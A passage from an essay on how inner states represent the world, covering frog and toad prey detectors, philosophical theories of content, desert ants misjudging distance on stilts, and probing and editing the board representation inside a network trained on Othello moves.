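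Virgo and colleagues deliberately allow a machine's beliefs to be consistent but wrong, since a system that reasons well in one environment may end up in another. Suppose the inputs alternate, +1, −1, +1, −1, starting from a total of 0. On the two-coin reading, the machine alternates between 50% and 75% forever and never learns the pattern. On the odd reading, it predicts every input correctly. Whether the machine is mistaken depends on which reading we choose, so its error on the two-coin reading does not count as misrepresentation.

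Considering a system's actions as well narrows the possible interpretations, but not to one. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) also ascribes a goal to the system, and requires its actions to be the best ones given its beliefs and that goal. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical model of a decision in which the agent cannot see everything that matters.) This requirement excludes nothing if the goal is achieved equally well whatever happens. A stone credited with such a goal meets the requirement by lying still. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which looks only at a system's outward behaviour, accepts that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and that treating it as an agent is optional.

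Virgo and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a machine's history might determine which consistent reading is correct, if a designer intended one of them or evolution selected for it. The machine's workings alone cannot determine this. For the running total, a designer's notes could settle whether it is about coins or rooms, although the standard would then come from a person, as it does for the thermostat. An animal has no such notes, so the evidence would have to come from what its ancestors gained by responding as they did.

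## Frogs that snap at pellets and ants that walk on stilts

Several philosophers have tried to work out what an animal's inner state is about from what its ancestors gained by responding as they did. Their usual example is the frog, which snaps at flies but also at airgun pellets that move past in the same way. The example goes back to an experiment on the frog's eye.

### The frog's "bug perceivers"

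A frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, yet a dangled bit of meat will fool it. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) investigated how much of this selection happens in the eye rather than the brain. Earlier physiologists had tested frogs' eyes mainly with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues also used objects a frog might eat or flee from. They moved these around the inside of an aluminium dome with a magnet on the outside, and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve.

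They found four main groups of fibres. One responds to sharp edges, moving or still, another to moving edges, and a third to dimming. The remaining group, which they called net convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. When a dark square 8° wide came into view edge first, such a fibre did nothing, but it responded well if a corner came first. (The full moon is about half a degree wide.)

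In one test, Lettvin and colleagues used a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. Waving the photograph in front of the eye produced no response. Moving a fly-sized object across the photograph produced an excellent response, which disappeared when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. They wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

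The fibres' official name was better than "bug", because they respond to anything with the right outline and motion. "Bug" is the kind of hopeful label that McDermott later mocked in computer programs. The frog lay still under a moist cloth throughout, so the recordings show what excites the fibres but not what makes a frog snap.

### Worms and anti-worms

The German neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert started from the behaviour instead. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, he describes moving black shapes in a circle around a common toad and counting how often it turned towards them. The toad turns often towards a stripe that moves lengthwise, as a worm does. If the same stripe moves broadside on, which Ewert's laboratory called the "anti-worm", the toad doesn't treat it as prey. The stripe's orientation alone makes no difference,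 since a horizontal stripe counts as a worm when it moves sideways and as an anti-worm when it moves up or down. Toads make this distinction as soon as they stop being tadpoles, before they have caught anything.

Ewert found the same preference in neurons called T5.2 in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, but not earlier in the visual pathway, in the cells of the retina. When a worm-like stripe approached a freely moving toad, such a neuron fired rapidly just before the toad turned or snapped. An anti-worm produced one or two impulses, and the toad stayed motionless. After damage to a neighbouring region that normally inhibits the tectum, both the neurons and the toads stopped responding differently to worms and anti-worms. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these neurons made toads try to catch prey that wasn't there.

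This evidence that the cells help the animal recognise prey is much better than the frog recordings. But Ewert warned against calling the cells worm detectors, because they respond more strongly to worm-like objects but also respond to others. He thought "prey detectors" was more accurate, since their firing reflects how well a stimulus fits the category of things toads try to catch.

Toads also distinguish between worm-like patterns. They gradually stop responding to a pattern that keeps reappearing, and Wang and Ewert suggest in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads* that this may save them from chasing leaves in the wind. After a toad has stopped responding to one pattern, some others will make it respond again, but this often doesn't work when the same two patterns are shown in the reverse order. So "worm-like thing" is too coarse a description of what a toad can register.

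### A fly, food or a small dark thing

Philosophers have mainly considered three answers to what the frog's state is about when it snaps. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on which is right:

| If the state is about | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at an edible beetle | Snapping at an experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Frog food | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
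| A small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Mistake |

Frogs with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand and even their own limbs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

Jerry Fodor argued that facts about natural selection cannot settle which of these answers is right. If nearly all the small dark moving things in a frog's habitat were flies, snapping at small dark moving things was as useful as snapping at flies. The usual reply is that a trait spreads because of some of its effects and not others. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors to survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. The reply works for hearts but doesn't settle the frog's case. Frogs got fed by responding to small dark moving things, so the prey's appearance and its food value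 both helped the detector to spread.

Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He looked for a natural mistake in the magnetic bacteria described earlier, but saw that the magnet's function could be described as indicating either water without oxygen or the direction of the local magnetic field. On the second description, a bacterium that somebody lures upwards with a bar magnet has made no mistake. In 1986 he therefore added that an animal must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that its state could not be about any fixed list of signals.

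By that standard, a frog with only a built-in detector represents nothing definite, and there is no fact about whether the pellet fooled it. Toads can learn to treat the experimenter's hand as prey if they repeatedly see it together with a mealworm. But it would be odd if a young toad's first worm meant nothing to it and a later one meant something, when the same cells respond in the same way. Dretske later stopped applying the requirement to all content and kept it only for content that explains behaviour.

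Ruth Millikan interprets the signal by looking at the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system spread because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when there was food where they snapped. On Millikan's view, the signal is therefore about frog food, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. Critics reply that this reasoning makes the signal's meaning too specific. Snapping also failed to help frogs when the fly was infected or a crow was nearby, so the signal would have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

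Paul Pietroski pressed a different objection with an invented species, the kimu. A mutation lets some kimu see red and enjoy it, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. But if a red flag were planted among the snorf, Pietroski argues, the kimu would walk straight up to it, as we would expect if their state were about red. Millikan accepts this, and answers that what a state represents need not be what causes it, since a tortoise couldn't otherwise recognise anything as food. But the kimu cannot recognise snorf, so her theory seems to describe why the mutation spread more than what the kimu have in mind.

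Karen Neander's answer avoids this. Natural selection can only have favoured a sensitivity that ancestral frogs had, and their eyes were never sensitive to nutrition. They were sensitive to how things looked, so the frog's visual state is about something small, dark and moving, and the toad's is about something worm-like. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, unlike a brain-damaged frog that snaps at a hand.

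Neander's answer fits Ewert's results best, but that judgment assumes that a state can be about a feature only if the animal's senses respond to it. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) points out that this assumption comes from Neander's theory, not from the research on toads, so using the research to confirm the theory would be circular. Scientists also disagree about how to describe such contents. Of three studies that mention the same kind of nerve cell in moths' ears, one refers to bats' echolocation calls, another to the risk of predation by bats, and the third to ultrasound.

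One of Ewert's results is a better candidate for a mistake than snapping at a pellet. Toads snap at the leading end of a black stripe on a white background, but with a white stripe on black they aim at the trailing end and usually snap behind it. Nothing is there, so the toad is wrong whether its state is about flies, food or small dark objects. If the state is only about darkening, which attracts toads, it is correct, because the background gets darker again just behind a white stripe.

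### Content as a gloss

Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, thinks that Neander wins the argument against Dretske and Millikan, but that explaining the toad's behaviour doesn't require the contents that any of the three propose. Once researchers have found the cells that mediate prey-catching and specified exactly what activates them, Egan argues, saying that the cells represent a worm-like thing is only a convenient way of describing what they respond to. Evolutionary history doesn't help, because researchers can't say what natural selection favoured the cells for until they have mapped the cells' responses.

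Egan calls content a "gloss", an informal description that a theorist adds for some purpose. The comments below Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* apply this to the frog. A theorist might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how the process helps it survive, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how prey-catching works. A reader objected that calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it. Egan replied that we do describe what we want explained in such terms, but the explanation need not use them. That seems right, since a question asked in everyday words can often be answered in chemical terms.

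Egan's view combines the redundancy objection with the charge of projection, but the charge applies only to people who forget that the gloss is theirs. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes the view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism about the mind. It remains controversial. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, are uneasy about treating the inner structures as real and their contents as a matter of convenience, and Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that content is sometimes part of the scientific theory itself. Psychologists also routinely explain perception by how accurate it is, which is hard to do if accuracy exists only relative to a gloss.

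Egan has the stronger argument about the toad. "Worm-like stimulus at this spot" summarizes what the cells respond to, and "prey" predicts less. But the argument depends on the case being simple. If an animal could enter the same state in many ways and used it for many purposes, a list of what activates the state would no longer be a short substitute for saying what the state is about.

### The dog and the bone

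Suppose a dog digs in the garden and we say it believes there is a bone there. Stephen Stich thought that our intuitions about this case conflict. We would explain a person's digging in the same way, by what they want and where they think it is, which suggests that the dog has beliefs too. But the dog knows as little about bones as Davidson's dog knew about trees, and it might be just as happy with a plastic one. Stich held that we can comfortably say what someone believes only if they share many of our related beliefs, so none of our sentences seems to state what the dog believes.

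Davidson's stronger conclusion, that dogs have no beliefs, also rested on an argument about surprise. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised. Davidson held that this surprise requires me to notice that my earlier belief was false, so a creature without the concept of a belief could be startled but not surprised in this sense.

David Armstrong suggested in the 1970s that we normally intend such reports de re. On this reading, "The dog believes there is a bone there" can be literally true of an animal without our concept of a bone. Armstrong expected that we could eventually also describe the dog's own way of classifying things. Stich worried that Armstrong was promising a description nobody had. Ewert's work with stripes shows how researchers might get one. By varying one feature at a time, he found a category that he could describe in English, though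 no ordinary English word expresses it.

Another reply is that sharing a concept is a matter of degree. A four-year-old knows much less about bones than a surgeon does, but we still say that the child believes there is a bone in the soup. Stich himself later treated a belief report as a claim that the subject's state resembles the one we would be in if we sincerely said the same words. How close the resemblance has to be depends on the conversation. On this view the sentence about the dog can be true, but its truth depends partly on the speaker's purposes, which concedes something to the content objection.

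Davidson's argument from surprise is weaker. Rescorla's rats adjusted what they had learned when events contradicted it, without needing to think "my belief was false." Davidson could deny that this counts as surprise, but then an animal can be wrong and correct its error without being surprised.

### How a desert ant finds its way home

The ant *Cataglyphis fortis* forages in the Sahara, often on flat ground without landmarks. It wanders about until it finds food and then runs almost straight back to its nest. It does this by path integration, which means keeping track of each stretch of the journey and adding them up:

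distance east = sum of (length of each stretch × cosine of its angle from east)

distance north = sum of (length of each stretch × sine of its angle from east)

An ant that has gone 6 m east and then 8 m north is √(6² + 8²) = 10 m from its nest, which lies to the south-west. To work this out, it needs a compass and a measure of distance. The compass uses the position of the sun and the polarisation of skylight, as *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* explains. Nobody knew how ants measured distance until Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf altered the length of their legs in 2006.

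The experimenters trained ants to walk 10 m along a straight channel from the nest to a feeder. They then caught ants at the feeder and glued pig bristles to the legs of some to make stilts, cut the legs of others to make stumps, and left the rest unaltered. They gave each ant a crumb of food and put the ant in a parallel channel with no nest. Once an ant has gone as far as it needs to, it turns round sharply and paces back and forth in search of the entrance, so the experimenters could see how far away it had taken the nest to be.

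If ants measure distance by their strides, they should take as many strides home as they took on the way out. At 13 mm a stride, 10 m is about 769 strides. The third column below multiplies that number by the strides the experimenters filmed in a separate set of ants:

| Legs on the way home | Average stride | Length of 769 strides | Median distance before searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.0 mm | 10.0 m | 10.20 m |
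| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 11.4 m | 15.30 m |
| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 6.6 m | 5.75 m |

The 25 ants on stilts went too far, and the 25 on stumps stopped too soon. Injury doesn't explain these errors, because the same ants judged the way home correctly after later walking from the nest to the feeder on their altered legs. With their outward and homeward strides matching again, they searched for the nest after 10.55 m on stilts and 10.25 m on stumps.

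The experiment also counts against rival explanations. Ants on stilts walked slightly more slowly than normal ants, so if they had judged the distance home by how long they had walked on the way out, they would have stopped a little short of 10 m. They can't have been measuring effort, because ants judge distance well whatever load they carry. The apparent motion of the ground contributes only a little to their estimate. In an earlier experiment, ants relying on it alone would have walked 26 m, but they walked 11.24 m.

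The stride account correctly predicts the direction of the error for both groups of ants, but it predicts the size only for the ants on stumps. Wittlinger and colleagues found that their first prediction for the ants on stilts was significantly too short. They raised it to 14.25 m by assuming that these ants had run home at 0.48 m a second, which would have lengthened their strides, although they measured an average speed of 0.29 m a second. The prediction for the ants on stumps needed no such adjustment.

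A later paper from the same laboratory, *The desert ant odometer* (2007), refines the idea of a step counter into a stride integrator that accounts for stride length and walking speed, since an ant's strides get longer as it speeds up. In a talk announced by The Company of Biologists, Wittlinger adds that ants combine information from their legs with the apparent motion of their surroundings.

### Where an insect keeps direction and distance

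Most of what researchers know about the neurons involved comes from flies and bees. The important region is the central complex, in the middle of the insect brain. In fruit flies, a bump of activity moves across a set of neurons there as the animal turns, acting as a compass. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* describes other neurons that seem to encode the direction the fly is trying to go. These influence pairs of steering neurons, which turn the fly left or right toward that direction.

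Flies also seem to need such neurons to use a remembered direction. Rockefeller University's *Flies use directional memory to track a scent* reports that when flies left a plume of scent, cells called FC2 signalled the way back to its edge. Flies with silenced FC2 cells could not return. But the flies remembered only a direction, because a drifting scent has no fixed place. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* suggests that they store this direction in the strengths of connections between neurons, but this is still a hypothesis.

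The storage of distance is less certain. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* explains a model of the bee brain by Stone and colleagues, in which one set of cells signals heading along eight directions, 45° apart. A second set, called CPU4, accumulates a signal of the bee's speed, adjusted by its heading. In simplified form:

amount stored for a direction = sum of (length of each stretch × cosine of its angle from that direction)

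For a journey of 6 m east and 8 m north, the stores for east, north-east and north would hold 6, 9.9 and 8. Across all eight stores the amounts form a wave. The position of its peak gives the direction travelled, and the height of the peak gives the distance. Home lies in the opposite direction. The model fits the anatomy of the bee's brain, but bees measure speed mainly by eye and ants mainly with their legs. If the ant's brain works similarly, recordings from its CPU4 cells should show a lower peak after a walk on stilts than after a walk of the same distance on normal legs.

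### A mistake with a size and a direction

The ants are better evidence of misrepresentation than the frog. A frog's snap at a pellet is a single event, and whether it counts as a success or a failure depends on how we describe it. The ants missed in opposite directions depending on whether experimenters had lengthened or shortened their legs, and they stopped missing when their outward and homeward strides matched. The test channel contained no nest, so the ants were not responding to the sight or smell of it. They were using something they had stored on the way out to determine when to stop, and after the change to their legs it no longer matched the actual distance.

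A critic could still argue that the ant's stored quantity is about the number of strides, so an ant on stilts that walks 769 of them has made no mistake. But a stride count alone doesn't fit an ant that allows for longer strides when it walks faster and also uses its eyes. These sources of information all normally vary with distance. This resembles Dretske's requirement of several routes to one thing, although the ant's routes are mostly built in. A critic could instead say the quantity is about "the total length of the strides as they would be on normal legs", but that is an estimate of distance, and it is wrong on stilts.

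A car's odometer makes the same kind of error. If the car is fitted with larger wheels, the odometer records too little distance, by an amount we can calculate. A predictable error is therefore not enough for misrepresentation, because people set the standard for the odometer, as they do for the thermostat. Nobody set a standard for the ant, but an ant that misjudges the distance fails to find its nest in the desert whatever we call its inner state, and the system presumably evolved because it got ants home. The case for saying that the ant misrepresents distance is thus stronger than the case for the odometer, even though the ant's mechanism may be almost as simple.

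Egan would not accept this. On Egan's account, a system that adds makes a mistake by the standard of addition if it is given 57 and 43 and produces 99. Egan treats desert ants as computing a vector in this sense. But an ant on stilts may have added perfectly, and then it is wrong only under the gloss that the sum is a distance. Egan can explain everything the ant does with the computation and the fact that strides normally correspond to distance. Still, a theorist has much less freedom to choose a gloss here than with the frog, because a gloss that left out distance would not explain why the ant adjusts for its speed.

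Tyler Burge, who believes that many animals really do represent the world, raises a different objection. *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) argues that being useful is different from being accurate, so a biological function alone cannot make a state accurate or inaccurate. Burge also counts a system as perceptual only if it has constancies, which track a property such as an object's size while its effect on the senses varies. The toad may do better than the ant by this test. Ewert found that in freely moving toads, neurons in the tectum responded to an object's real size, while those in the retina responded to its apparent size. The ant's allowance for speed is similar in some ways, but it concerns the ant's own movement rather than an object it perceives.

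Even if the ant misrepresents distance, it may not believe anything about its nest. One sign of belief would be using the stored information for something besides going home. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* reports that ants trained to visit two feeding sites could take a new shortcut to the second when they found the first empty. The suggested explanation is that they compare a stored vector for the second site with their current position. This is more flexible than the frog's detector, but it might still be a fixed routine for finding food. The devaluation test used on rats could help tell whether it is. If ants that had learned to avoid the food at the second site stopped taking the shortcut before tasting the food there again, they would be combining where the food is with whether they want it.

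## A network trained on Othello moves

Ewert worked out what counts as prey for a toad by showing toads stripes and recording from single cells. In an artificial neural network, a program that computes its output from many simple sums, a researcher can read and change every number but still has to decide what to look for. The first researchers to look inside a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello used the wrong categories, and a later team found better ones.

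### Moves without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change the colour of discs far away, so working out which moves are legal means keeping track of every change so far.

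Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict the next move in Othello games, using only lists of moves such as C5 or F4. Four of the board's 64 squares hold discs from the start, so the lists contained 60 different moves. Nothing in them indicated that the game has a board, colours or rules, or that B4 is next to C4. One version of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 games between tournament players. Most later research concerns the version trained on random games.

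After training, that version's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorization doesn't explain this accuracy, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time in games it had never encountered.

However, legal moves alone are weak evidence that a network keeps track of a board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the game.

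### How a probe works

The Othello network has eight layers. After each move, every layer produces a list of 512 numbers, which are part of the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen category from such numbers, in four steps:

1. The researcher runs the network on many games and saves its activations after each move.
2. An ordinary program replays the same games and labels each square as black, white or empty.
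3. The researcher adjusts the probe until it predicts the labels from the activations as well as it can. The network itself doesn't change.
4. The researcher tests the probe on new games.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which gives each label a score by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding up the results:

score for "black" = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂

It then outputs the label with the highest score. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of calculation, so it can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

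A successful probe shows only that the activations correlate with the label. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the child's own knowledge of their age doesn't come from those bones. Likewise, the network might not use the information the probe finds. A powerful probe might also compute the label on its own. In the extreme case, Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, it could recover the list of moves from the activations and replay the game, so the probe would be working out the board rather than reading it from the network. Researchers therefore also try their probes on a null model, here a network with random weights.

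Li and colleagues' linear probes mislabelled at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% to 29% they mislabelled on a random network. Their nonlinear probes mislabelled as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda suspected that anyone who really understood the network would not need such a powerful tool. He examined individual neurons and noticed that some were active on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when the move number was odd, and to the reverse when it was even. Because the players alternate, these two patterns are the same when described by player instead of colour, with an opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's own disc on E2.

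In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore trained linear probes with different labels. A disc was "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Squares labelled correctly, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
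| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe on a randomly initialised network reached only about 35%, roughly the rate for guessing among three labels, whereas Li and colleagues found that linear probes on a random network were right about 72% of the time. Their figure is easier to explain, because a weighted sum can detect which squares have been played, and even a random network preserves some of that information. The 99.6% is far above both figures.

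The linear probe, at 75% accuracy, had apparently learned almost nothing about the colour of the discs. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square but picked disc colours at random would be right about 50% + ½ × 50% = 75% of the time.

Suppose the network stores +1 for a square if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and also stores whose turn it is:

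| Player to move | Disc on the square | Number for the square | Number for the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | White | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 |

Multiplying the two numbers gives the colour, +1 for black and −1 for white. But a linear probe can only add, and the numbers in each column add up to zero in both the black rows and the white rows. Whatever weights the probe uses, its average score is the same for the two black rows as for the two white rows, so it can't separate them. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply, and Nanda guesses that Li and colleagues' probes had learned to do this. If so, the probes translated the network's categories into the researchers' own, which hid the mistake. Chris Olah, another researcher, had predicted that the network's representation was linear and that the nonlinear probe was doing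 extra computation on top of it. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected the representation to be nonlinear.

In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" suit the task better than "black" and "white". Swapping the colour of every disc on the board turns black's legal moves into white's, so a network that ignores colour needs only one set of rules to predict both players' moves. There was also evidence that did not come from probes, since parts of the network that carry information forward from earlier moves often drew on only one player's moves, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changed. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also compared the two sets of labels and found that the linear probe worked even on a network with a single layer.

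So black and white were the observer's categories. People watching a game see coloured discs, but the lists of moves contain no colours. Nanda and colleagues say the episode shows the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The colours were not entirely wrong, since they can be worked out from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, but it was a mistake to treat them as the distinction the network itself uses.

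A category that a linear probe can read is more plausibly the network's own, because each layer starts by computing weighted sums of the activations and so can use the category directly, without first decoding it. This is a good reason, but it won't settle every case. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of the quantity that Newton's law uses, and they suggest that the choice may be "in the eye of the beholder".

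The new labels also imply more than the evidence supports. The network predicts moves for both sides and has no side of its own, so "mine" means only "belonging to the player about to move".

### Changing the inferred board

To find out whether the network uses what the probe reads, researchers can intervene, changing the activations and seeing whether the predictions change to match. A linear probe makes this easy, because its weights for each label define a direction in the activations. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square at every layer:

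new activations = old activations + α × direction for "mine"

They chose the size of α and then let the network finish its calculation. If the changed board had four legal moves, for example, they took the network's four most probable moves and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, judged against the changed board, the network averaged 2.72 errors when they left the activations alone and 0.10 when they edited them. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and also reported nearly perfect results from such edits.

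Li and colleagues had already done a harder version of this test with their nonlinear probes. They changed the inferred board into positions that no legal game can reach, and average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for these positions, because they never occur in its training games.

After these edits, the network makes mistakes much like those of the ants on stilts. The list of moves still implies the original board, but the network predicts the moves that would be legal on a different one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses three conditions for calling an internal feature a representation. It must help cause the system's behaviour, the system must use it in a way that explains its success, and it must be capable of being wrong. The edited board seems to meet all three. The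 paper also cites an argument that training gives internal states functions, much as natural selection does. People chose the prediction task, so the standard of success comes partly from them, as it does for a thermostat. But nobody specified that the network should meet that standard by representing the board, or by sorting discs into "mine" and "yours".

The interventions did not show which labels were right, though. Edits based on the nonlinear probe for black and white worked about as well, leaving 0.12 errors on average. These edits were much more complicated, because they required a repeated search for activations that would change the probe's answer, whereas Nanda and colleagues only had to add a fixed direction. Both kinds of edit show that the predictions depend on something with the structure of a board, but they do not show how best to describe that structure.

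### Legal moves before the board

The linear edits show that the represented board influences the network's outputs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) overstates this in saying they demonstrate that the board "causally determines the model's outputs". If the network always worked out its moves from the board, the complete board should be correct at an earlier layer than the set of legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by applying their probes, and the network's own final step for choosing a move, to every layer. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. This happened more often as the game went on, even when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the legal moves legal.

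A likely explanation is that the network uses shortcuts. Late in the game few squares are empty, and a move to any of them is more likely to be legal, so the network may not need the whole board. It still uses its internal board to some extent, since editing that board after move 30 reduced average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

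The network may infer the board using many shortcuts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites research that describes the network's calculations as "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one neuron pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. It does this even when it shouldn't, and later layers have to correct the result. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, or chains of simple questions, to describe rules of this kind.

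A person would follow the game by updating the board after each move, but the network can't, because it has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. Local rules may be the best it can do. Using them doesn't show that the network lacks a representation of the board, because a map drawn from many rough measurements is still a map. But it counts against saying that the network understands the rule for capturing discs, since someone who understood it would apply it the same way everywhere.

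### Whether the board is coherent

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how the squares relate to one another. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a mapping that would align one network's activations with another's. The aligned activations had similarity scores between 69% and 97%. They consider this much stronger evidence that the networks represent a board than the earlier probes provided, but that seems wrong, because the comparison doesn't involve a board. Two networks' activations might align because both store the order of the moves. In the examples Yuan and Søgaard show, the square that the network represented most similarly to its predicted move was right next to it, which is more relevant evidence.

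With enough training, all seven models made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%. The increase is puzzling because once a network has made a legal first move, predicting the second is another one-move prediction.

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 tests are more informative about whether a network's board is coherent. Different openings can lead to the same board, and the same moves should then be possible afterwards. Openings that lead to different boards should allow different continuations. Vafa and colleagues tested both versions of Li and colleagues' network for this, and also replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones to see whether they could still finish the game legally:

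| Games used in training | Same board, same continuations | Differences between boards detected | Legal games with 10% of moves replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| Tournament | 0% | 27% | 5% |

The version trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues had studied, passes the test easily. The version trained on tournament games fails, although Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had labelled more than 90% of squares correctly on it. The test may be partly unfair to this version, because it counts a move as possible only if the network gives it a probability above 1%, and a network that imitates experts should give a low probability to legal but foolish moves. But this doesn't explain the illegal moves the network makes after an unexpected move.

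A network that Vafa and colleagues trained on the shortest taxi routes in Manhattan is even clearer evidence that a successful probe guarantees little. A linear probe correctly identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but the network treated two routes to the same place as equivalent in only 10% of cases.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Othello would use the board in a new task. They assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random and retrained the networks to predict these numbers from lists of moves, using only a few examples. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same board. A transformer, the type of network Li and colleagues had used, scored 0.70 out of 1 on this measure, no better than the 0.71 of a transformer that had never been trained on Othello. Four other types of network benefited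 from their Othello training, but none scored higher than 0.70. When Vafa and colleagues retrained networks to output the board, the boards often contained mistakes but still had the right set of legal moves. They concluded that the networks were often recovering only "enough of" the board to find those moves.

This doesn't show that the board was missing before retraining. Activations can also carry information about the order of the moves, and a retrained network may start to rely on that instead. But the result does bear on whether the network believes a square is occupied. Newen and Starzak's first criterion for belief was flexible use of information, and there is good evidence that the network uses its board for one purpose but little evidence that it uses it for others.

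### How the mistake came to light

The probe for black and white failed because it was too simple to translate between the network's categories and the researchers'. The more powerful probe was almost always right, so its results gave no reason to question the labels. Researchers knew how badly the simple probe had failed because they could check its answers against the true contents of every square, which an ordinary program can work out, and compare its results with those from a random network. Descriptions in ordinary language can rarely be checked against known answers.

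Nanda arrived at the better labels after noticing neurons that switched on and off with each turn. A probe could not have produced them, because it can only sort activations into the categories it is given. The new labels then did better than the old ones on the same kind of linear probe, and the interventions showed that the network used what they described. If Nanda hadn't noticed the alternating neurons, researchers might have believed for much longer that the network stores colours in a nonlinear form.

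"Mine", "yours" and "empty" are probably not the network's only categories either. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could also pick out discs that had just changed colour. When they removed this signal for one such disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would have been legal if the disc had not changed, and average errors by that standard fell from 1.69 to 0.49. Someone describing an Othello position would probably not mention which discs had just changed colour, because this doesn't affect which moves are legal.

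## Meaningful features found in untrained networks

Nanda's method of examining individual neurons would be far too slow for a large language model, so researchers have automated the work. One program splits a network's activations into features, and a language model then names each feature. But a procedure designed to produce names might produce them for any network, which is the triviality objection again.

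### How a feature gets its name

The program that does the splitting is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations from one layer of a larger one. It learns a long list of directions, and rebuilds each set of activations by adding up a few of them:

activations ≈ z₁ × direction 1 + z₂ × direction 2 + z₃ × direction 3 + …

Each direction is a feature, and z measures how active that feature is. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping nearly all the z values at zero.

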